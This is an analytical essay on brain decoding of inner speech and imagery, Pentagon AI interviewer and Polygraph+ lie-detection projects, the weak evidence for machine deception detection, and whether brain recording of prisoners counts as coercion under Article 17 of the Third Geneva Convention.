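Silent speech interests an interrogator more than a story played through headphones, because prisoners never say aloud most of what they conceal. The best results in decoding it come from implants. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had severely impaired speech or none at all because of a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons had placed small grids of electrodes in each person's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech.

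Inner speech produced a weaker version of the brain activity seen when the same person tries to speak. Three participants silently spoke sentences the researchers gave them, and a decoder turned the activity into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Only two participants tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The researchers had trained the decoders on up to an hour of instructed inner speech, as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech.

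The team also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she held the sequence in memory, the researchers could decode the directions better than chance from a speech area of her brain, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do this with a single arrow, which hardly needs rehearsing. Two other participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

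Some private inner speech can therefore be decoded if a task makes people put things into words. But the decoded speech consisted of short sequences of directions and numbers, and it came from people with electrodes in their brains. The team could not decode complete, intelligible sentences during free thinking.

### Mind captioning

Many memories are not verbal. A detainee may remember the safe house as a picture, and a method from Japan tries to decode such images. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six volunteers with fMRI for about 17 hours each while they watched or recalled short silent videos. He trained a decoder on the brain activity each video evoked to predict the meaning of its written captions, expressed as numbers. To describe a new brain recording, the software starts with a meaningless placeholder and changes the words over 100 rounds, keeping the versions whose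 meaning best matches the decoder's prediction.

When the volunteers watched a video, the resulting description identified it among 100 videos about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. When they recalled a video with their eyes closed, the best volunteers reached nearly 40%. These figures come from averaging five recordings per video, although single recordings also gave usable descriptions. The volunteers were native Japanese speakers and the descriptions were in English. This might appeal to an interrogator because it suggests that the method does not depend on the prisoner's language.

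Shuffling the words in the descriptions made the videos harder to identify, which shows that the descriptions capture some relations between things as well as the things themselves. Horikawa could not tell how much the method relies on typical scenes. It might, for example, describe a man biting a dog as a dog biting a man. He calls the output an interpretation shaped by the language models and captions used, not a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind.

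### Words from outside the skull in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newest non-surgical work uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet of sensors measures the weak magnetic fields of active nerve cells. It is about as fast as EEG, but conventional machines need a shielded room. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people reading or listening in three languages. MEG was easier to decode than EEG, and reading was easier than listening. Processing all the words of a sentence together improved accuracy by about half.

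Most of that improvement may have had nothing to do with the brain. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that the software cuts out a three-second stretch of recording from the start of each word. Neighbouring stretches overlap, and the amount of overlap gives away how long each word lasted. Since "the" is shorter than most words, duration alone narrows the choice. They retrained the decoder on artificial signals containing no brain activity and compared how often it chose the right word from the 50 commonest:

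| What the decoder received | Accuracy |
|:---|---:|
| Brain recordings, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Word timing only | 22.9% |
| Brain recordings, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, each word separately | 5.8% |

When the words were kept separate, real recordings outperformed the artificial signal by less than four percentage points. The main experiment used one listener, but the researchers reproduced the effect in 32 more people.

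Their own method decodes each word separately, combines several responses to the same word, and uses a language model to choose a likely sentence. The word error rate was 65.6% with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five. That is good for a method without surgery, but the test conditions made decoding easier. The vocabulary had only 92 words, the software was given the number of words and when each began, and the listener had supplied about 80 hours of recordings. The method was also decoding words that the person had heard. The starting times of a prisoner's thoughts are unknown, and he won't repeat a word in his head five times on request.

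The 36.6% and the 92% from 2023 do not show that errors have fallen by more than half. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, does not pool scores from different tasks, because choosing among candidates, recovering gist and transcribing exact words require different tests. For example, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026), a company report, claims 64.1% accuracy, but this is how often the right word was among the decoder's ten best guesses.

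EEG, the easiest method for an army to carry, is further behind. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the correct stretch of audio was among the ten best matches up to 70.7% of the time with MEG but only 25.7% with EEG. Some researchers have therefore set more modest goals. *Brain-CLIPLM* describes an EEG system that first looks for keywords, then uses a language model to build a sentence around them. Much of the detail then comes from the language model, which is a drawback if somebody intends to act on it.

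### Can a decoder work on an unwilling person?

The Texas researchers concluded in 2023 that nobody could use their decoder on a person without that person's cooperation. NIH wrote that a decoder "could only work for the person on whom it was trained". Cooperation includes keeping still, supplying training data, attending to the task and not thinking of something else. Recent work has affected some of these more than others.

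fMRI still requires subjects not to move. The 2023 volunteers, who were members of the laboratory, wore custom-made headcases, and according to Huth (2023), in *Reporting Summary*, none moved enough for the team to discard any part of a scan. Their results are weak evidence that a decoder would work on a prisoner who clenches his jaw and twists his head whenever he can. Captors might restrain him, which raises separate legal questions, but the decoder would then have to work while he strained against the restraints. A successful test on volunteers told to spoil the recording by moving would show that stillness is no longer necessary. Implants tolerate movement better but require brain surgery.

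The need for training data has weakened most, from 16 hours of stories to 70 minutes of silent film. Tang and Huth point out that using film can obscure the link between the data someone provides and what others can decode from it. A detainee might agree to watch cartoons during a "medical" scan without realising that the recordings could help decode language. Similarly, Kunz and colleagues found that an implant decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech. Still, collecting 70 minutes of usable film data requires a person to stay in the scanner and watch. The need for training data from the subject would disappear if a decoder could produce accurate text for someone it had never recorded before. Horikawa expects better alignment between brains to reduce the data needed from willing participants, and he calls for regulation partly for that reason.

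Attention still matters a good deal. When Tang and colleagues played several speakers at once, their decoder reproduced whichever one the listener was attending to. In the captioning experiment, results for most volunteers were close to chance while they were only reading the cue, and improved once they deliberately pictured the video. The arrow and counting tasks required slightly less cooperation, because participants did not have to intend any inner speech, but they still had to do the task, and a prisoner can refuse to count shapes. A decoder that recovered what people heard while they were trying to ignore it would be stronger evidence that cooperation is unnecessary.

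Volunteers could defeat the 2023 decoder by thinking of something else. When they named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story, the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing. Participants in the transfer and captioning experiments were not asked to resist, so neither experiment shows that this defence has weakened. The Texas team worried that it might, and Huth explains that they kept the resistance data out of their public release in case somebody used the data to find ways around the defence.

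It is unclear how long a person can keep resisting. A rested volunteer can easily name animals for the length of a story, but an exhausted prisoner might lapse after ten minutes, though training might help. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, report from scans of eight people that "louder" inner speech goes with more activity in those areas. This suggests, but does not prove, that a loud enough private monologue could drown out a quieter thought. To find out whether this defence fails, researchers would have to pay people to hide what they were hearing, teach them to resist, scan them for hours, and see whether the decoder still worked.

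Kunz and colleagues built protections into the device. In one version, the decoder stays off until the user silently says a keyword, which the system handled correctly 98.75% of the time with one participant. In another, the team trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. Both would protect a patient from accidentally revealing private thoughts through her implant, but not a prisoner, whose captors would control the software and could leave out these protections.

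### Retrieving a withheld memory

Even if a detainee keeps still, provides the data, pays attention and does not resist, an interrogator would face a harder task than the ones in these experiments. When a person hears a story, the words reach the brain at known times and the researchers have a transcript. When someone attempts to speak, he is trying to get the words out. But a withheld memory is mostly inactive. These decoders work on brain activity during the recording, so the memory has to come to mind before they can decode it.

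A question might bring the answer to mind. A detainee who is asked where the weapons are may find it hard not to picture the place, just as the woman with the arrows seems to have named directions without being told to. This is the best reason to take the possibility seriously, and it means silence may not be a complete defence.

The nearest experiment had poor results, however, even though the participants had implants, wanted the research to succeed and had nothing to hide. Kunz and colleagues prompted them to think about things like their favourite food or a favourite film quotation, and ran the inner-speech decoder on the recordings. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team chose not to report the decoded text because they could not be sure that it represented the participants' actual thoughts.

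Mind captioning did recover memories, but they were of videos Horikawa had chosen. The volunteers had watched the videos repeatedly and practised linking each one to a written description. Before each attempt they read that description, then pictured the video as vividly as they could. An interrogator who could write the description would already know what he was trying to find out. He could instead compare the decoded text with a list of 100 possible hiding places, but the real one would have to be on the list, a limitation long familiar from recognition tests. Even for the best volunteers, the decoded descriptions matched the wrong video more often than the right one.

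These decoders also cannot distinguish a memory from an invention. The 2023 decoder produced text from stories people heard, stories they imagined and films they watched. If a detainee vividly pictured a farmhouse that does not exist, a decoder might therefore give the interrogator a clear description of it.

The language model adds a further risk if an interrogator gives it the case file to improve its guesses. It would then be more likely to produce sentences that fit his theory, especially where the brain signal was weak, and he might mistake his own suspicion for a confession. A researcher can catch this error by checking the output against the transcript of the story, but an interrogator has no transcript and would have to search the place named in the output.

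## The Pentagon's AI interviewers and credibility tools

The best-documented case of a defence body weighing how much of an interview to hand to AI is that of the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which checks the backgrounds of people who hold or want access to secrets. The agency has worked on software that looks for signs of emotion or dishonesty in speech, faces, text and bodily signals such as heart rate. This work concerns vetting rather than interrogation, and the tools do not read the brain. Cameras and microphones can record most of these signs without touching anyone, which avoids the practical obstacles of scanners and electrode caps, but the agency still has to show that the recordings reveal who is lying.

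### An avatar with a person behind it

A DCSA slide from May 2025, which journalists obtained through an open-records request, shows a flowchart of one design. As Military Times describes it, a computer-generated interviewer, or avatar, faces an applicant for a security clearance. A camera and microphone beside the applicant feed sound, video and a running transcript into several large language models, and the system estimates the applicant's emotional state. A human investigator watches and types questions for the avatar to ask.

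In this design, the investigator chooses the questions, so he is in the loop for the questioning, while the software takes over part of the listening. This is nearly the reverse of what the phrase "AI interviewer" suggests, which is that software asks the questions and a person judges the answers. The investigator is free to ignore an estimate that the applicant is anxious, but he can't easily check it, because he has no independent record of what the applicant feels.

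In 2022, DCSA officials wrote publicly that it was still an open question whether software could run a whole security interview, according to Military Times' *How AI voicebots threaten the psyche of US service members and spies* (2025). They called the preliminary results of mock sessions "encouraging" and cited longer, more natural interviews as a benefit. Bradley Moss, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers accused of leaking, objected that someone would have to observe the avatar and be able to stop the process and enter the room. His condition would put a human on the loop even if the software chose every question.

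The agency's spokesman, Royal Reff, said that it had developed its voice agent to reduce interviewers' gender and cultural biases, and that it needed to understand such systems because others around the world were already using them, including state and local police in the United States. Pentagon officials said that AI voice agents can now guide interrogations worldwide. The article gives no example of an armed force that questions detainees this way, so the remark is better evidence of why the Pentagon is interested than of what other militaries do.

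Reff said that none of the volunteers in the agency's tests had reported psychological harm. But Renée Cummings, a criminal psychologist at the University of Virginia, pointed out that experiments with a recent prototype excluded people with mental disorders. Real security interviews typically don't exclude them, so the tests provide little evidence of how the system would treat or judge an applicant with severe anxiety.

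### Machines that ask questions

The CIA had experimented with automated questioning by the early 1980s. A 2025 Military Times article describes a transcript of a purported conversation between an AI program and an alleged spy called Joe Hardesty. The program asked open-ended questions and looked for correlations between Hardesty's behaviour and his words to find topics he might be sensitive about. It also built questions from his answers. When Hardesty said that the questioner would "do in" (destroy) his government if given the chance, the program repeated the phrase and asked why he thought so. He answered that the questioner was anti-democratic.

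In 1983 the CIA joked that Hardesty was lucky because he could end the session with the off switch, which he could not do in "a true overseas interview situation". The remark shows that the agency was at least thinking about people who could not leave, but it doesn't prove that anyone used the program on a real prisoner.

The Pentagon later ran a proper experiment to test whether people would admit more to a talking avatar than on a paper or computer questionnaire, according to Gizmodo. The National Center for Credibility Assessment, which trains polygraph examiners and now belongs to DCSA, built the avatar and tested it on 120 US Army trainees in a mock clearance interview about mental health, drugs, alcohol and criminal history. The trainees admitted more to the avatar about alcohol and mental health, but their answers about drugs and criminal charges were almost the same, according to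 Security Magazine.

The avatar followed a dialogue tree, a script in which each answer determines the next question, and did not use a language model. Vice compared the script to an automated telephone menu. The result came from comparing the avatar with questionnaires, so it doesn't show that an avatar does better than a human interviewer. The trainees also had no real clearance at stake, and a person who expects to lose his job over an old arrest may be less forthcoming.

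People's beliefs about the machine seem to matter more than how it works. *It's only a computer* describes an experiment in which participants had a clinical interview with a virtual human. The researchers separately varied whether a person or software controlled it and which one participants believed was in control. Those who thought they were talking to a computer were less reluctant to disclose things about themselves and less concerned with making a good impression. Whether a person or software was actually in control affected only how easy participants found the system to use.

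This is a problem for the design in the slide. Applicants who know that an investigator is typing the questions may lose any candour the avatar encourages. The agency could avoid this by hiding the investigator, but applicants would then be confiding in someone they didn't know was there.

The effect may also reverse when people have something to hide. *Interviewing Suspects with Avatars* tested a virtual agent that asked mock suspects ten questions in a fixed order, starting with why they had come to the university and working up to whether the signature on an incriminating document was theirs, while a sensor measured how much they sweated. The study found that avatars were more effective when suspects perceived them as human. A patient who wants help and a suspect who wants to avoid blame may respond differently to a machine, so the clinical result is a poor guide to how a captured soldier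 would respond.

A machine can also draw out admissions because people fear it will catch them lying. A former CIA officer, writing in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, recalls that applicants volunteered old drug use, minor security lapses or undeclared relationships when examiners merely suggested that a chart showed an anomaly. This can happen whether or not the chart means anything. Unlike a score, an admission also gives the investigator something to check, since he can ask when the drug use happened and who else knew.

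### Polygraph+

The avatar was part of a wider effort to modernise the polygraph. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited companies to build prototypes under the name Polygraph+. According to ExecutiveGov, the unit wanted three kinds of tool: sensors that need no contact with the body, software that combines their data into a score, and aids to help the evaluator reach a decision. The Pentagon was also interested in software that analyses language.

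The sensors were to measure breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, pupil size and eye movements, according to DefenseScoop. They also had to accommodate unspecified "next-generation signals". That phrase could cover brain activity, but none of the named signals comes from a brain recording.

Vendors had to validate their sensors against the measures already in use. This can show that a camera counts heartbeats as well as a cuff does, but not that either device detects lies, because a camera that perfectly reproduced a polygraph's readings would also reproduce its mistakes.

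In 2023 the unit chose two companies. According to Stanciuc's *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (2026), Presage Technologies claims to measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, while a prototype from Altec Research tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Four universities, including Carnegie Mellon and MIT, joined the work, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*. DCSA's credibility centre has separately led research on detecting deception from tiny eye movements while people answer questions on a screen. That project appears in budget papers for 2025 under the uninformative label "Insider Threat", according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*.

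The 2027 budget request calls the main programme Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Military Times puts its cost at $31 million, while Stanciuc gives $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million in 2027. Stanciuc noted in late September 2026 that Congress had not yet approved the money. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* points out that the total could be higher, since the budget lists the programme's overall cost as continuing. The money would pay for scoring algorithms, decision aids, thermal cameras and other contactless sensors. DCSA argues that these sensors could speed up tests and remove inconsistencies caused by examiners attaching equipment differently. It plans to use the tools to vet staff and look for insiders who might leak or spy.

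Automated scoring would change the examiner's job even if he kept the final say. Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer who has represented polygraphers as well as people disputing their results, told Military Times that today's machine only records the body's reactions, which a human examiner interprets. Under the plans Zaid reviewed, AI would produce an opinion for the examiner to review. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it) could make the examiner reluctant to overrule that opinion.

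DCSA already divides the work in a similar way in background checks. In June 2026 Defense One (2026) quoted a description in which AI makes "little tiny decisions" and passes a package of evidence to a senior analyst, who draws the conclusion. How much protection this offers depends on what the software includes in the package. If it discards a document that would have cleared someone, the analyst may never know the document existed.

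### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 an anonymous Pentagon official told Defense News that AI-based analysis was "a force multiplier for our human investigators, not a replacement". The official considered a human essential for the "contextual reasoning and emotional intelligence" that such interviews require. The AI models were part of a larger programme, which the official called both Polygraph+ and Credibility Assessment Modernization. Under the second name, the Air Force, DCSA and academic laboratories had worked since 2019 on software to detect sentiment and "deceptive speech".

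Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research defended the work that same month. He said algorithms that process subtle physical, vocal and linguistic cues might give investigators a more objective baseline and flag answers that a person should ask about again. He acknowledged that a prototype would need further rigorous testing before anyone used it.

On 30 September, after Defense News asked for a response to criticism of these tools, DCSA gave a different account. It said its "active research and development" on a project called Modernizing Polygraph did not use generative AI, large language models, facial coding of emotions, or analysis of the voice or micro-expressions (very brief facial movements). It also said that neither the Air Force nor the university that had drawn the avatar flowchart was involved in this phase, and that it would "continue to monitor" the excluded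 technologies in case they became useful.

These exclusions rule out the system in the May 2025 slide, at least as drawn, because it relied on language models. They do not rule out all AI, since software that scores heart rate and skin temperature need not be generative, and the budget request still includes AI scoring algorithms. DCSA did not address the other kinds of model its slides describe for finding "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. It also did not explain whether Modernizing Polygraph is the same project as Polygraph+, part of it or its successor, so it is unclear which spending the exclusions cover.

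The avatar's future is also uncertain. The version that the Army trainees met ran on a script and would not need a language model, and DCSA did not say whether it still wanted something similar. On 2 October, the agency declined to describe the project's scope or explain why it left out voice and face analysis. Sternstein (2026) leaves these questions open in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?*, a version of the Military Times article revised on 7 October. The agency may have abandoned the tools because they did not work or because they attracted criticism, or it may have moved them outside the project it was asked about.

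### How well people and machines detect lies

The polygraph is the baseline for comparison because DCSA wants to improve on it. Its sensors record bodily changes that can accompany lying but also have other causes. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) opens with the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, who offered to take a polygraph to show that he had not robbed a man in New Jersey. His mother died in the days before the test, and he was distraught when he took it. He failed, and after a trial he was sentenced to 11 years. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

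The Federation of American Scientists (2021) summarised a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON found that the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance" in questioning about a specific incident. It was not useful for screening or for remote use, the two things DCSA wants from Polygraph+. The group also examined laser and radar measurement, thermal imaging and eye tracking. It judged most of them unproven for detecting deception and none of them mature, and it called voice stress analysis "useless".

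The American Polygraph Association claims that polygraphs are 80 to 94% accurate, according to Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA*. In August 2026, investigators looking for the source of press leaks tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff. If one of the 50 was the source and the association's figures held for the other 49, the test would have wrongly flagged between three and ten honest people. A guilty person can also distort the results by pressing on a drawing pin in his shoe during neutral questions. This inflates his reactions to them, so his reactions to the important questions no longer stand out. A similar mental trick shrinks the difference in brain responses that a P300 test relies on.

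Voice, face and speech analysis has an even weaker record. Military Times reports that, according to research, AI has about a 50:50 chance of identifying a lie. David Markowitz, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, told the paper that he had seen no evidence of cues that either people or AI could reliably use to detect deception. He found very little support for the idea that brief facial expressions reveal the truth. He also doubted claims that AI can detect deception with 75% accuracy, since people are not that accurate and such systems often reflect how people judge deception.

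In the experiment reported in *Jumping the gun*, a virtual airport guard asked participants 16 questions about their luggage. Everyone could answer eight of them truthfully, such as whether they had packed the bag themselves, but the deception group had to lie on the other eight. The researchers timed the pause before each reply and found that deceptive answers came faster. An interviewer who takes hesitation as a sign of lying would have suspected the wrong people. A program could learn the opposite rule from these data, but it might then fail on liars who have to invent an answer on the spot. Sophie van der Zee, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, says in Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026) that no sign of lying appears in everyone, every time.

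Markowitz tested a current type of AI more directly by having Google's Gemini model examine audio and video of mock interrogations of people accused of cheating in a trivia game. Military Times introduces his results under the heading "AI is 'assuming dishonesty'", which suggests that the model tended to judge people dishonest. A model with this bias can seem accurate when most of the people it judges are lying. If it labelled everyone a liar, it would identify every liar and be 75% accurate in a sample where three quarters of the people are lying. Among clearance applicants, most of whom are presumably honest, it would be wrong about nearly everybody. Any test of these systems therefore has to report results for liars and truth-tellers separately.

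An undated DCSA slide also contains a 75% figure, but it is the accuracy goal for language-processing software that would interpret an interviewee's feelings. The investigator would still have to infer from those feelings whether the interviewee was lying, because honest people get anxious and some liars stay calm.

A simple model shows what this second step costs. Suppose the software sorts people into "anxious" and "calm" and is right with probability $a$ in either case. Let $q_L$ be the share of liars who are anxious and $q_T$ the share of truth-tellers who are. The software will label more liars than truth-tellers anxious, and the difference between the two shares is

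$$(2a-1)(q_L-q_T)$$

With $a = 0.75$, the first factor is one half, so the software preserves only half of any real difference. If, for illustration, 60% of liars and 50% of truth-tellers are anxious, it will label 55% of the liars and 50% of the truth-tellers anxious. Someone who treated "anxious" as "lying" would be right 52.5% of the time in a group with equal numbers of each. Software that read feelings perfectly would raise this only to 55%, because the link between anxiety and lying is weak.

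The strongest argument for continuing the research is that more training data might reveal better cues. Software can combine many faint signals that a human examiner would miss, and a combination may be harder to fake than any single signal. But, as with a brain decoder for lies, the developers need examples in which they know who lied. The Pentagon official said in July that the models had learned mainly from volunteers in laboratory studies. The Air Force also trained an early language model on text from Twitter and Reddit. Zaman explained that this taught it slang and everyday vocabulary, which would help it follow an interview but not identify which speakers are lying.

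Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, told MIT Technology Review that DCSA's archive of real polygraph tests offers no reliable benchmark, because nobody knows whether the examiners' verdicts were correct. Software trained on those verdicts would learn to agree with past examiners. It could match them in 95% of new cases without catching any more liars than they do.

Attempts to use such systems outside the laboratory have not settled the matter. BORDERS, a University of Arizona centre, built a kiosk, also called AVATAR, that interviewed people while monitoring them for unusual behaviour with cameras, microphones and eye trackers. The centre describes a field trial at an enrolment office for a trusted-traveller programme in Nogales. The kiosk compared each person's reactions with their own baseline, so that it would not flag people merely for being nervous about the interview.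 The European Union funded a similar border project, iBorderCtrl. Qubit reports that both projects ended quietly.

EyeDetect, a commercial product from Converus, is designed to detect lies from the eyes. A member of the company's own advisory board said in 2020 that he did not use it and would be reluctant to do so in the field, The Intercept (2023) reports. He said the data were still relatively limited and came mostly from one laboratory, and he wanted other researchers to replicate the results first.

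Two lawyers who handle security clearances would welcome a better test. Zaid told Military Times that a scientific advance in establishing the truth would generally be good, and Greg Rinckey, a former Army lawyer, called the present equipment outdated. Both asked for evidence that the new tools are accurate. According to Digital Trends, DCSA has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes the polygraph's limits. To provide it, the agency would have to test the software on new people, independently establish whether they were telling the truth, and publish how many honest people the software flagged. The truth is hard to establish for real applicants, because someone who passes and is never caught may be either honest or a spy who avoided detection.

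## Coercion, consent and freedom of thought in law

Unlike an applicant for a security clearance, who can walk out of the interview if he gives up the job, a prisoner of war can't leave, so the law limits what his captors may do to make him talk. The main rule, Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, obliges a prisoner to give his name, rank, date of birth and serial number. His captors may ask for more, but the article bans torture and "any other form of coercion" to obtain information. They also may not threaten or insult a prisoner who refuses to answer, or expose him to "unpleasant or disadvantageous treatment of any kind".

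According to *Article 17* (2021), a chapter of the commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this protection lasts from the moment a person falls into enemy hands until final release. Rules like this are hard to enforce because questioning often begins soon after combat, when emotions are intense and there may be little supervision.

The Convention does not define coercion, and few lawyers have considered how the term applies to brain recording. In *Paving the Way for Mind-Reading*, a student note in a Duke University law journal, Zarrilli (2022) found only one earlier scholarly publication on using brain recording to interrogate foreign detainees. In that 2005 publication, Sean Thompson concluded that the practice would violate the Geneva Conventions, but Zarrilli argues that a painless recording would not.

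### Is an unwanted recording coercion?

The argument that it is coercion runs as follows:

1. Article 17 forbids captors to use any form of coercion to secure information from a prisoner.
2. The result "recognised" is information, and it comes from the prisoner.
3. A method is coercive if it takes away or impairs the prisoner's free will.
4. A P300 appears whether or not the prisoner wants to reveal that he knows the safe house, so recording it against his wishes takes away his choice.
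5. The recording is therefore coercion.

The premise about free will is the disputed one. The ICRC adopted it in its 2020 commentary, where the decisive factor is whether a method "deprives or impairs the prisoner of the exercise of free will and autonomy". On this reading, the answer might differ between two kinds of brain test. An fMRI lie test requires the prisoner to answer questions, so he can defeat it by staying silent, but a recognition test works without an answer.

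In a 1961 opinion on truth serum, the US Army's Judge Advocate General reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. A captured soldier has a duty to keep military information from the enemy. The opinion held that Article 17 protects him in carrying out that duty and therefore rules out "inquisitorial" methods that go beyond ordinary questioning. Zarrilli replies that the drafters wanted to protect powerless prisoners from abuse and were not concerned with whether the captor learned any secrets.

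His own argument starts from the word "coercion":

1. When states drafted the Convention, coercion ordinarily meant using or threatening force to make another person do something.
2. Article 17 forbids captors to "inflict" coercion, a verb that people normally use for something painful or unpleasant.
3. The phrase "any other form of coercion" makes torture one kind of coercion, so the other kinds must share something with torture, and the obvious candidate is suffering.
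4. An EEG causes no pain, and the person in the cap doesn't have to say or do anything.
5. Recording an EEG is therefore not coercion.

The history gives him some support. The 1929 Geneva Convention banned "pressure" on prisoners to obtain information. After the Second World War, a British military court tried German interrogators who had allegedly overheated prisoners' cells, denied them medical care and struck them. The court required the prosecution to prove "physical or mental ill-treatment". Experts who worked on the new text in 1947 said they aimed to prohibit "maltreatment of any kind whatsoever".

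Zarrilli also thinks the free-will reading has absurd results. If coercion means that a prisoner's will has given way, interrogators could deprive him of sleep and food without coercing him, provided he never talked. This objection is fairly weak, because a method can be judged by whether it leaves a prisoner free to keep his information, whether or not it succeeds. His stronger objection is that nobody can say how many slaps it takes to destroy free choice. But his own reading has a similar problem, because he does not settle how much suffering counts as harm.

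The step from torture to suffering is the weakest part of Zarrilli's case. Torture and lesser forms of coercion also share a purpose, since interrogators use both to get what a prisoner has decided not to give. The wording of Article 17 fits this description as well as it fits his. He also assumes, in a footnote, that reading someone's mind causes no mental suffering, because the data are no more sensitive than those from a DNA test or a polygraph. But a DNA test does not reveal where a prisoner's comrades are hiding, and a prisoner who believes that a brain-reading cap will do so could be terrified even if the cap doesn't work.

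A different worry, raised by the legal scholar Jonathan Marks in 2007, is that a brain test showing only that a prisoner knows something would act as a screening tool, and interrogators would then treat the people it flagged more aggressively to get the details. Zarrilli answers that captors already suspect many prisoners because of their rank or behaviour and still question them lawfully, and that a test would spare those it cleared. The second point has some merit. But most of the people flagged could be innocent, as in the camp with the weapons cache, and the officer would have a number to justify suspecting them.

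Finally, Zarrilli argues that captors would ignore a ban because the technology is too tempting, and that once they had broken one part of Article 17 they would disregard the rest. The drafting committee had considered this kind of temptation. It noted in 1949 that a state holding prisoners "would always try to obtain military information from them", but it still made the rule stricter.

### A forced cap, a bargain and a hidden sensor

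The three readings of Article 17 lead to different answers in the three cases below. Most of these answers are inferences, because the readings' supporters did not discuss every case.

| Case | Coercion removes free will | Article 17 protects the duty of silence | Coercion requires suffering |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Guards force an EEG cap onto a prisoner | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if painless |
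| A prisoner accepts a scan in exchange for better conditions | Lawful if he can really refuse | Unlawful | Lawful |
| A remote sensor records a prisoner without his noticing | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |

Zarrilli's answer on the forced cap depends on his belief that EEG needs very little cooperation. He points out that it tolerates some head movement and that an interrogator can place the cap on a detainee's head. But a prisoner can close his eyes or pull the cap off. To get a usable recording, guards would have to hold him down or threaten him, which is coercion on any of the three readings. A British–German agreement of 1918, which Zarrilli cites as a forerunner of Article 17, prohibited "forcible means of any kind" to make prisoners give information. Forcing the cap on someone who has refused to answer also looks like "unpleasant" treatment under the last part of Article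 17. The forced cap is therefore probably unlawful even if the recording is harmless.

He thinks a forced fMRI scan is a closer question but still probably legal. Guards would have to put the prisoner on the table and immobilise his head, and a claustrophobic prisoner might suffer enough for the procedure to count as coercion.

A bargain in which a prisoner agrees to a scan in return for some benefit is harder to judge. Prisoners of war cannot renounce their rights under the Convention, but a prisoner who freely agrees to a scan may not be giving up any right, because nobody has coerced him. Whether he agrees freely depends largely on what the captor offers. Under the US Army's manual, as Zarrilli quotes it, implying that a detainee will lose legal protections if he doesn't cooperate is coercion. An interrogator therefore can't offer food or medical care that the prisoner is already owed,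 but he might offer something extra, such as a television.

Offering even a television in return for a scan could be a problem if most prisoners accept, because those who refuse would then live in worse conditions than those who agree. The 1918 agreement expressly protected refusers from "a less favourable position than other prisoners". Article 17 is less explicit, but its ban on disadvantageous treatment could cover the same situation. Prisoners also need to know what they are agreeing to, including any later use of the scan to train a decoder.

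A hidden brain sensor is hypothetical, but contactless cameras like those in the Pentagon's polygraph project could realistically be hidden. A hidden sensor need not involve force or pain, and it does not change the prisoner's behavior. The ICRC's wording might still cover it, since the prisoner never gets to decide whether to reveal anything. But the same could be true of a hidden microphone that picks up a conversation between two prisoners, and it would be odd to call that coercion. Privacy and freedom of thought are a better basis for objecting to a hidden sensor.

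### Other detainees and the US Army's manual

Some detainees are not prisoners of war but civilians protected by the Fourth Geneva Convention, which bans "physical or moral coercion" against them, particularly to obtain information. The ban uses the verb "exercise" rather than "inflict", so Zarrilli's argument from the word "inflict" doesn't apply to it. In civil wars, the article common to all four Geneva Conventions bans cruel treatment, torture and humiliating or degrading treatment but doesn't mention coercion, so a painless recording is harder to challenge.

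The Convention against Torture applies in peace and war. It defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering, for purposes that include obtaining information, with an official's involvement. A single EEG session would not meet that definition. The Convention also requires states to prevent lesser cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and two European human rights cases that Zarrilli discusses indicate roughly where such treatment begins. In one, British forces had made suspects stand against a wall, hooded them, exposed them to loud noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights found this inhuman but not torture. In the other, it held that needlessly restraining a man for two hours was not severe enough to count as inhuman treatment. An hour in an EEG cap might fall below the threshold by itself, but a week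 of sessions with a sleep-deprived prisoner would probably reach it.

A more specific US statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 42*, bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody, whatever their nationality or location. It defines such treatment as cruel and inhumane treatment that the US Constitution prohibits, so a detainee could not use it to challenge every painless test.

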